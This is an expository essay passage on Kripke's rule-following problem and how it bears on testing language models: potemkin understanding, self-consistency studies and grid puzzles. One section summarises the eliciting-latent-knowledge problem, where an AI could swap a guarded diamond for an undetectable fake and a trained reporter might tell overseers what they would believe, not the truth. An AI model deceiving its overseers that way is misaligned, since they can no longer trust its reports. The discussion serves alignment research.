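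The count of sortings limits what an observer can conclude from some answers. The sceptic goes further, claiming that even an observer who knew everything would find no fact about which concept a person meant. Kripke agreed that the quus hypothesis is "absolutely wild", but it is difficult to say what rules it out.

Nelson Goodman had earlier posed a similar problem about predictions. An object is *grue* if it is green before some chosen time and blue afterwards. If the chosen time is next New Year's Day, every emerald anyone has examined was grue as well as green. The same observations then support both the prediction that emeralds will be green in January and the prediction that they will be blue.

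W. V. Quine described a version of this problem in translation. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine thought a translator could keep any of these readings, whatever the speaker said next, by adjusting the translation of other words such as "same".

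Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested Quine's worry in an experiment. A program had to learn an invented language from a speaker's descriptions of 32 scenes, which varied in shape, colour, motion and number. In one run, the program accepted "red triangle" as the meaning of "zumu", which actually meant "red and fast". The program accepted at least one false translation in 12 of 50 runs when it checked its guesses on random scenes, but in none when it picked scenes on which its remaining guesses disagreed. In some other runs, no available scene could distinguish two meanings, so the program reported all the remaining candidates instead of choosing one. Quine's problem is real even in this tiny world, but most of the ties between meanings held only for the scenes already shown, and a better choice of scene broke them.

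### What might rule out quus

The most popular reply to Kripke's sceptic appeals to dispositions, so it counts what the woman *would* have said as well as what she did say. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125, which rules out the original quus. But the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them.

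Simon Blackburn answered that dispositions can cover cases that are never actually tried. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Paul Boghossian's objection that the glass is unlike a person adding enormous numbers. The glass would still be the same sort of glass near Alpha Centauri, but a woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers, and what somebody with that brain would say tells us little about her.

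People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer for the function she means, and she has made no mistake. Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers that a person stably gives in normal conditions, when she isn't drunk or exhausted. The sceptic can still say that she means something like quus and regularly gets it wrong even in normal conditions. Kripke's deeper complaint was that meaning plus determines what she *should* say, while a disposition is only a fact about what she will say.

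What counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, so it isn't enough to reply that plus is simpler than quus. Let "bleen" mean blue before New Year's Day and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before New Year's Day and bleen afterwards", and they would find our word the odd one. *7.6 Limitations* gives a purely logical example, in which objects with three on-off features x, y and z are redescribed using three new features a, b and c. Each new feature is on when an odd number of certain old ones are. In the new vocabulary, "an odd number of x, y and z are on" is just "a", while "y" becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are on".

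David Lewis tried to escape this dependence on vocabulary by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use, and that natural ones are better candidates for what we mean. On his view, adding is a way of going on as before, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and functions on numbers. Another problem, which also affects the appeal to simplicity, is that the woman would have to compare hypotheses to find the simplest or most natural one before she could know that she means plus. She seems to know this without making any such comparison.

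In Kripke's own solution, no fact about the individual settles what he means. We say that Jones means plus by "plus" when his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. Saying this is useful because it tells us which grocers we can trust to count out five apples. But the whole community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether *we* mean plus or quus. Some philosophers have concluded that meaning is a basic fact that nothing else explains, though Kripke thought this view was desperate.

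### From people to networks

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the same replies to language models and find them all inadequate. The replies may answer Kripke's sceptic no better for models than for people. But a tester usually only wants to know what a model will do next, and some of the replies help with that.

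The appeal to dispositions carries over best to networks. A researcher can copy a network, ask it anything, and start again from the same state, which nobody can do with a person, so she can find out whether it would say 125 or 5. But the problem of mistakes becomes much more pressing. Barman and colleagues trained networks on addition and found that they were almost always right on numbers as long as those in their training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Such a network may have learned addition and carry it out badly on long numbers, or it may have learned a function that matches addition only up to that length. The collapse alone doesn't show whether the failure is one of performance or competence.

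They also gave larger models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked for every step. On pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those also had correct steps. At 35 digits it got 39 sums right. The incorrect steps are good evidence that the model didn't get most of its correct five-digit sums by correctly following the rule. They are weaker evidence that it lacks the concept of addition, since it may have used another sound method, just as a person might add in her head instead of using the layout her teacher showed her.

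In Kripke's discussion, simplicity was supposed to settle what somebody meant, but for a network it helps to explain what training produces. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite experiments in which networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, which gives some reason to expect plus rather than quus. The objection about self-knowledge doesn't apply here, because the tester is comparing hypotheses from the outside. But what is simple for the network need not match what looks simple to us. A bias towards simplicity also doesn't always favour the intended concept, since "odd" is a much simpler rule than "prime".

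Naturalness is less useful. If Lewis is right, we may be able to use it to decide which concept to attribute to a network whose behaviour fits several, but the network's next answer could still fit a less natural one.

Philosophers disagree about whether the appeal to a community works for models. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that Mandelkern and Linzen side with those who trace the reference of a model's words to the people it learned them from. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues instead that without a practice of mutual correction like the one Brandom describes, a machine can match the pattern of addition but doesn't follow the rule. A tester can leave this dispute open because, as Barman and colleagues point out, a practice determines which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them. Even if "prime" in a model's output means *prime* because that is what the writers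 of its training text meant, the model may still wrongly call 121 prime.

### The truth and what the grader believes

A better question could break the ties discussed so far that matter for prediction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes one that is much harder to break.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would still look good. The system must in some sense have the information that the diamond is gone, since it used that information to predict the video. So its developers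 train an extra part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The *direct translator* translates what the system's own model of the world implies about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

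| What happened | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Can the grader mark the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, by a simple plan | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief obviously took it | no | no | yes |
| A perfect fake has replaced it | no | yes | no |

The two reporters disagree in the last row, and the developers could ask the question there. But they have only one reporter, and they don't know which kind it is. To learn anything from a "yes", they would have to know whether the diamond is real, which is what they wanted the reporter for. So the two reporters tie on every test that anyone could in practice run and mark.

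A surprising "no" would be more informative, because the human simulator never contradicts what a person would believe, but it would not prove that the reporter is honest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, and describes a reporter that would defeat it by picking at random from the situations that fit what a person can see. That reporter would sometimes say that the diamond is gone, regardless of what the system has inferred.

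The natural remedy is better training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws, the operator exploits number 9, and the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates those observers will get the answer wrong, and training will penalise it. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws will get it right, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The developers could use AI assistants to extend what people understand, but a reporter that imitates these better-informed people would still miss attacks that they could not understand.

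If the graders sometimes get an answer wrong, the tie breaks in the wrong direction. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores better in training than the direct translator does. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved two theorems along these lines:

1. If the grader makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, then every system that does as well as possible under that grading, in any conditions, says what the grader believes rather than what it believes itself.
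2. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems *may* produce one that says what the grader believes.

The second theorem is less pessimistic than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and only for training that has no preference among systems that perform equally well. The experiments on simplicity show that real training does have preferences. If those preferences favoured the direct translator, developers could get an honest system even if tests could not tell it apart from the human simulator. But the Alignment Research Center considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster, and in those cases a preference for simplicity would favour the simulator.

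The experimental evidence is mixed. Harris and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong models, trained on the answers of weaker ones, corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes and repeated others. So training doesn't always produce the function that copies the grader. In their own experiment, Harris and colleagues rewarded a small model for agreeing with users about one-digit sums, even when the users were wrong, and told it each time how easily swayed the grader was. Afterwards they told it that the grader couldn't be swayed at all. It then accepted a wrong sum on 22 percent of problems, compared with 48 percent for a model with ordinary training, though three of the nine runs barely improved. The experiment shows that a description of the grader can shift a model from pleasing answers to correct ones, but everyone involved could check the sums, and the vault problem arises when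 nobody can tell which answers are correct.

### Which rivals to take seriously

Quus and the human simulator are both rivals that fit all the available answers, but they should be treated differently. Rivals like quus exist for any finite body of evidence, whether it comes from a language model, a schoolchild or a physics experiment. If Kripke's argument shows that a model doesn't grasp addition, it shows equally well that the person citing it doesn't. Barman and colleagues conclude from the quus argument that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use, but children also learn to add from finite use. The collapse on long numbers is much better evidence for their view, because children who can add in columns don't usually fail that way.

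A rival concept becomes a practical concern when someone can name it and give a reason the system might have learned it. The human simulator is one such rival because the training answers came from people's beliefs, so training rewards copying those beliefs. "Odd" is another because it is simpler than "prime". Which rivals are plausible depends on whether a person or a model is taking the test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, and so gets every haiku wrong in the same way. A few questions are enough to reveal her misunderstanding because people misunderstand haikus in a limited number of ways, but a model might misunderstand them in other ways.

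By this standard, a sceptic who says that a model may answer 5 to 68 + 57 has given its developers nothing to investigate. But they could test whether the model adds correctly only when the numbers are no longer than those in its training, and they have a reason to do so, because other networks have failed on longer numbers.

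## Why exams written for people can mislead about models

A teacher can usually tell whether a student understands haikus by asking a few well-chosen questions, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan built a theory of exams on this observation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Developers often report their models' scores on school, medical and maths exams written for people, and the researchers wanted to know whether those exams keep their construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure) when a model takes them.

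### Keystones and potemkins

The theory starts with all the texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that somebody might call a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set H contains every interpretation that people might have, including f* and all the human misreadings.

In this example, the correct interpretation of "haiku" is a poem in three lines of five, seven and five syllables, though poets are less strict. The table shows how this interpretation and four wrong ones sort three poems.

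| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5, about a traffic jam | 5-8-5, about snow | 4-4-4, about a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | yes | no | no |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any short poem in three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, and about nature | no | no | no |
| 5-7-5, or any three lines with a frog in them | yes | no | yes |

Suppose that people only have the first four interpretations. A student who accepts the traffic jam poem can't think that haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern or that they must be about nature. If he also rejects the snow poem, he can't think that any three lines will do. The two questions together leave only the correct interpretation, and neither is enough alone. They form a *keystone*, a smallest set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.

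Presumably no person has the fifth interpretation, but a model might learn it. The best-known haiku is Bashō's about a frog jumping into a pond, and its English translations seldom keep to 5-7-5, although books call them haikus. A model that had learned the fifth interpretation from these translations would answer both keystone questions correctly and then call the third poem a haiku. The question about the third poem would then be a *potemkin*, a question about a concept that a model gets wrong although it answered the keystone questions correctly. The word comes from Potemkin villages, façades put up to look like prosperous settlements.

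The theory depends on people making few, orderly mistakes, and there is good reason to think they do in school subjects. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) uses two collections of questions that teachers and researchers have labelled with known misconceptions. One contains real multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are tied to particular misunderstandings, so the option a pupil picks is a clue to what the pupil believes.

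People's ideas of a concept vary more when no exact rule defines it. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites research showing that people differ markedly in what they think defines a concept and in which things they count as examples of it. This hardly matters for "prime number", but for a concept like "catastrophizing" there may be no single f* that all competent people share.

### When a keystone works for a model

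Let L be the set of interpretations that models might have. The main theoretical result in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* is that keystones are a valid test for models if L = H. This follows from the definition of a keystone. If models can only have interpretations that people have, the questions that expose every confused person also expose every confused model.

A weaker condition is enough. Imagine a model that takes a haiku to be any text of exactly 17 words. No person thinks this, so L and H differ. But the traffic jam poem has 17 syllables, two of them in the word "traffic", so it has at most 16 words and the model wrongly rejects it. The keystone has caught a mistake that it was never designed to catch. What matters is that no wrong interpretation open to the model passes:

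- For every f in L, if f agrees with f* on the whole keystone, then f = f*.

This is the definition of a keystone with L in place of H. It allows models to have misreadings that people lack, as long as each one leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. It also allows models to lack misreadings that people have. So defending an exam doesn't require showing that models misunderstand things the way people do. Refuting it requires finding a misreading in L that gives the right answer to every keystone question, rather than just showing that models make mistakes people don't.

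The four researchers define L too broadly, though, because they include the interpretations of *any possible* language model. Some possible model follows a quus-like rule that departs from 5-7-5 only for poems nobody has written yet, so no practical exam could meet the condition. The condition becomes useful if L contains only the interpretations that training might plausibly produce, such as the one about frogs.

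Even if a model has potemkins, its exam score can still predict how it will do on other questions from the same exam. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of the questions should get about 95 percent on another random sample, however it interprets the concept. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts performance outside the exam, which is what an examiner cares about with a human candidate.

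### Thirty-two concepts

To test whether real models have potemkins, the researchers chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what you have already put into it). They used a correct definition as the keystone for each concept, because we trust a person who can clearly define a haiku to know what one is. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct.

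The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

- *Classify.* The model decided whether a given example was a true instance. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the model's training had ended, so it could not have memorised them.
- *Generate.* The model wrote an example of its own under constraints. A literary prompt might ask for a piece about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
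- *Edit.* The model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

The researchers reported a potemkin rate for each task, counting only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% | about 72.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | about 40% | about 60% |
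| Edit | 0.40 | about 40% | about 60% |

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because a model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Suppose a model knows the answer to 45 percent of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It will get about 27.5 percent wrong, and doubling this gives the 55 percent it didn't know. This calculation makes sense for a model that either knows or guesses, but it has no clear meaning for a model that confidently applies a wrong concept, which is the case the theory describes. Readers can also easily mistake the 55 percent for the share of questions the models got wrong, which was 27.5 percent, because a potemkin is by definition a question that the model gets wrong.

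A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't give the questions to people, although the definition of a keystone refers to what people can do. Many students memorize a definition the night before an exam and can't apply it the next day. If people who can define "Pareto optimality" also misjudge a quarter of the examples, the definition was never a keystone, and a model that does the same hasn't shown a misunderstanding unique to models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on the same grid puzzles. The PotARCin benchmark applies the potemkin method to puzzles of this kind.

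*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, rather than measuring a human baseline. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme. A single convincing case shows that a good definition doesn't guarantee understanding in a model. But hand-picked cases can't show how many of the other wrong answers are similar, so they don't support the reported rates.

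The results also vary widely by subject. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only about 9 percent of the game theory examples but failed 63 percent of the time when it had to construct a game. Some construction prompts were demanding. One kind required a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and exactly a given number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality might well get this wrong without pencil and paper. The need for careful search is an auxiliary demand, and the better score on recognising examples suggests that this demand caused many of the failures.

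*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern, the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but then fails to carry it out. Having an ordinary program run the algorithm avoids this failure. The model's weakness in such cases is in keeping track of the steps.

The answer key for the psychological biases is open to doubt. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the majority vote about 41 percent of the time. The model may have a poor grasp of the biases, but sensible people can also disagree about whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism". The haikus and rhymes are better evidence because their right answers aren't a matter of opinion.

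To test whether one definition is too easy a keystone, the researchers simulated longer keystones in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it answered ten further questions correctly. Longer keystones helped only modestly. This is some evidence that the problem goes beyond definitions, though ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

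### Slips

An interpretation gives each text one fixed value, so under the theory a single wrong answer shows that a model's interpretation isn't the correct one, f*. Taken literally, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in "fire" doesn't understand haikus. People forgive such mistakes because they don't recur, and a tester can check whether a model's mistake recurs by asking the same question several times. Much of the generation data includes only one response per model for each concept, so it can't distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding.

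Even a recurring error doesn't always come from a wrong concept. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) sorted the mistakes of a poker-playing agent built on a language model. In about a third of them, the agent stated plausible inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that didn't follow. For example, it would describe its hand as "marginal" and fold when, under the rule, it should have played. Its mistakes consistently leaned towards caution, so they weren't random slips, but the agent went wrong in applying the rule, not in stating it.

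*KLEAR* (2026) reports errors that look more like misunderstanding. In 288 of 514 wrong answers from three Korean models, the model stated a rule correctly but misjudged its scope or conditions, which was the most common fault. Knowing where a rule applies is part of understanding it. Someone who can recite that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, but thinks every polite exchange is a contract, does not fully understand the concept. A count of potemkins alone would not distinguish these answers from the poker agent's cautious folds.

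### When a model contradicts itself

A model might give wrong answers because it consistently applies a wrong concept, or because it has no settled concept at all. To test for the second possibility, the researchers asked nine models to produce five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model an example it had produced and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. They called a mismatch between this answer and the original label *incoherence*.

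The overall incoherence score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. The rate was about 32 percent for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

This result doesn't fit easily into the theory that led to it. Suppose a model writes a poem as an example of a haiku and then denies that it is one. An interpretation has to give that poem either a 1 or a 0, but the model has in effect given it both. So the model has no single f, and the definition of potemkin understanding, which compares a model's f with f*, can't be applied as it stands. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent exactly when there is one set of valid responses such that the model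 accepts all and only those when it judges and produces only those when it writes. That set then serves as the model's f. If there is no such set, a tester can at best describe one f for writing and another for judging.

Reports should therefore treat incoherence and a consistent wrong concept as different findings. A model that consistently treats frog haikus as correct will write them, accept them and defend them. A tester who discovers the misreading can predict the model's next mistake, but comparing the model's answers with each other will never reveal it, because they all agree. A model that writes a 5-8-5 poem and then rejects it is less predictable, since its answer depends on how somebody asks. But a self-check exposes the problem without an answer key, and the model may be able to repair the poem.

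DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to consistent misunderstanding in the 2025 data. It contradicted itself about 2 percent of the time but got about 23 percent of the classification questions wrong. GPT-4o got slightly more of those questions wrong and contradicted itself sixteen times as often. The comparison is rough because each model produced its own examples in the coherence test and could have produced only easy ones. Still, two models with similar exam results may be failing in quite different ways.

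Models also seem to have trouble imitating a person with a wrong concept. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* describes an experiment in which seven models played students with particular misconceptions. A real student should change his answer when a teacher's comment addresses his mistake and keep it when the comment doesn't. The models changed their answers at a similarly high rate in both cases. This shows that a model can give a wrong answer typical of students without the stable misunderstanding that causes it in a student. It isn't evidence about the models' own concepts, because they were playing a part.

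### A model as its own examiner

Writing and marking questions by hand is slow, so the researchers also devised an automatic procedure:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects.
2. If it gets the question right, it writes five more questions on the same concept.
3. It answers each of them as well as it can. It also writes a version of the answer with a subtle mistake.
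4. In fresh conversations, the same model marks both versions.
5. Whenever the mark isn't the expected one, the researchers count a potemkin.

The resulting rate was 0.62, or 31 percent of marks before doubling. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* presents this as a lower bound. If the model marks its own answer as wrong, either the answer or the mark is wrong, so the model has misunderstood something. The rate doesn't count cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate should be higher.

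In one of the paper's examples, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked that answer incorrect. The answer was right, because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people.

Each count mixes errors in answering with errors in marking. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of questions wrongly, marks 10 percent of answers wrongly, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Answer and mark will then conflict in 18 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the reported rate, which is double that, will be 0.36. Both figures exceed the 10 percent of questions that the model answers wrongly, so neither is a lower bound on that share. The undoubled figure is at best a lower bound on how often something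 went wrong in writing, answering or marking.

Some failures in this procedure have causes other than misunderstanding. The prompt for the altered answers required a mistake subtle enough that only someone who knew the concept would notice it. If the model failed to insert a real mistake and then correctly approved the answer, the procedure counted a potemkin. The marking prompt required every part of the answer and its reasoning to be completely correct, which encourages a model to reject answers over minor flaws. Because half the answers were meant to be right and half wrong, a model that approved or rejected everything would score 1.0 regardless of what it understood. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.86 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.82, and a strong tendency to give the same mark could produce scores like these.

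The automatic procedure and the incoherence test also rank the models very differently, even though both measure how often a model disagrees with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the two least coherent models on the 32 concepts, but they had the best and third-best scores of the nine models on the automatic procedure. Either the two procedures measure different things or their results depend heavily on details of the questions and prompts. Either way, 0.62 is not a good estimate of how common potemkins are.

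### What has happened since

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the 32-concept benchmark, so there are no current potemkin rates to compare with 0.55 and 0.40.

The closest study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up on self-consistency co-written by one of the original researchers. It tested ten models on 491 concepts. Most of the models came from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produced something in response to a request and then judged whether its output met the request. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the result counted only if the model had first answered the original question correctly.

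Two of their twelve tests closely resemble the 2025 incoherence test. The models accepted 94 percent of their own examples of a concept and recognised 83 percent of their own non-examples as such. On the doubled scale, their average disagreement was about 0.23, almost the same as the 0.22 of 2025. This doesn't mean that models have stayed the same, because the new prompts asked for examples other than the standard textbook ones, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-5 recognised 96 percent of its non-examples and Mistral Large only 28 percent. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, was now almost perfectly consistent on several of these tests. It is the only model named in both studies, and the change in its score suggests that such numbers depend on the choice of concepts and prompts as well as on the model.

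Mancoridis and Hitzig also checked whether the disagreements were random slips. They ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92.3 percent of the runs gave the majority result. If every result had been a coin toss, that figure would have been about 69 percent. So random slips can't explain most of the disagreements.

A tendency to answer "no" might explain some of these failures. In one test, a model names an example of a concept and lists features that the example has. In a companion test, at least one of the features must be false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with all the lists it had made false on purpose, but also with 61 percent of the lists it had meant to be true. It may have been judging strictly rather than misunderstanding the concepts. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found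 a similar tendency when they showed five models thousands of definitions from an international standard, along with versions spoiled by deleting a phrase or swapping a word. Most of the models caught the spoiled definitions but also rejected many of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. It often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway.

This matters when testers use definitions as keystones. A model that writes a good definition of "software fault" may still reject the official one, and a tester who only asked it to write a definition would miss this. But an official definition can be badly worded, so rejecting it isn't clear evidence of misunderstanding.

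Mancoridis and Hitzig found a reason to be cautious about preferring self-consistent models. They compared each model's self-consistency with how many of 215 doctor-confirmed medical mistakes it repeated, such as failing to ask enough about a patient's fainting. The more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The finding rests on a small number of models, and it weakens substantially without one of the twelve tests, in which a model has to recognise that its own reasoning is incomplete. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would fall. The finding therefore isn't good evidence that consistency causes errors, but it fits what the frog haikus suggest, that a model can be completely self-consistent and still be wrong.

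The 2025 questions and labels are public, so the missing human comparison would not be hard to make. A researcher could ask people to define the 32 concepts, keep those whose definitions are correct, and give them the same examples to classify. If they classified nearly all the examples correctly, the definitions could fairly be called keystones, and the models' 27.5 percent error rate would be much stronger evidence of inhuman misunderstanding than it is now.

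## Correct answers from unintended rules in grid puzzles

Researchers have given the same grid puzzles to people and to models and asked both what rule they found, which provides the human comparison that the 32-concept study lacked. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first large set of these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right.

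Solving one puzzle is weak evidence that the solver understands the concept behind it. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) therefore made ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 in all. They kept the puzzles easy for people, who solved 91 percent with three attempts at each. GPT-4 solved 25 percent, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

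AI systems have since become far better at such puzzles, so there are now many correct answers to explain. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in a contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25 percent in December 2026, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

### One puzzle, two rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Models usually receive a grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Beger and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a rule that ranked the shapes by their colour codes. The rule fitted the demonstrations, but Gemini got the test grid wrong.

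In a simplified version with invented grids, suppose the model's rule is to remove the shapes with the lowest and highest colour numbers.

| Shapes, from top to bottom | Left by "remove top and bottom" | Left by "remove lowest and highest number" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: blue 1, green 3, yellow 4, orange 7 | green, yellow | green, yellow |
| Demonstration: brown 9, grey 5, red 2 | grey | grey |
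| Test grid A: red 2, yellow 4, light blue 8 | yellow | yellow |
| Test grid B: green 3, light blue 8, blue 1, magenta 6 | light blue, blue | green, magenta |

A model that uses the colour rule gets full marks on grid A but fails on grid B. The rule is a shortcut because the colour numbers are arbitrary and unrelated to top and bottom.

ConceptARC's designers knew that a few of their puzzles allowed shortcuts. They relied on variety, reasoning that no program was likely to solve most of a concept's ten puzzles using shortcuts. Variety works well against a program with one fixed trick, but less well against a model that looks for a new rule each time, because the model can find a different shortcut in each puzzle.

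### The rules behind right answers

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025. Each model had to return a rule as well as a grid. The team then sorted the rules by hand:

- A *correct-intended* rule captures the idea that the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
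- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

They sorted people's rules too, using answers from the original ConceptARC experiment. The table gives the results for correct grids when the models read the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
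| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, first attempt | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people did. But about 27 percent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people.

Some of the unintended rules were ingenious. In one puzzle, the task is to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. Shapes low in a pile tend to have squares missing because other shapes cover them, so this rule worked on the demonstrations and the test grids. It could fail if the top shape were a thin ring, which also fills little of its box.

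Other right answers may have been lucky. In one puzzle, the demonstrations left only two plausible answers, a light blue line along the top or one down the right side. o3's rule didn't include what decided between them, but picking one at random would be right half the time.

The difference between people and o3 is probably real, but its size is less certain than the table suggests. The experimenters asked people for their rule only if they had solved the puzzle, and they excluded 55 of 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations. Even then, the raters couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules that came with correct answers. Without those rules, the human rate of unintended and incorrect rules rises from 7 percent to about 9. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the rate would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's, but that is very unlikely.

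People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. This difference could partly explain why people's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, and the models' rules mentioned cells and rows more often. Nobody has tested whether people who read rows of digits would notice patterns in the numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that others have claimed humanlike reasoning for models based on scores in this same digit format. That is a fair answer to those claims, but it doesn't tell us how people and models would compare on the same input.

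### Whether the model used the rule it stated

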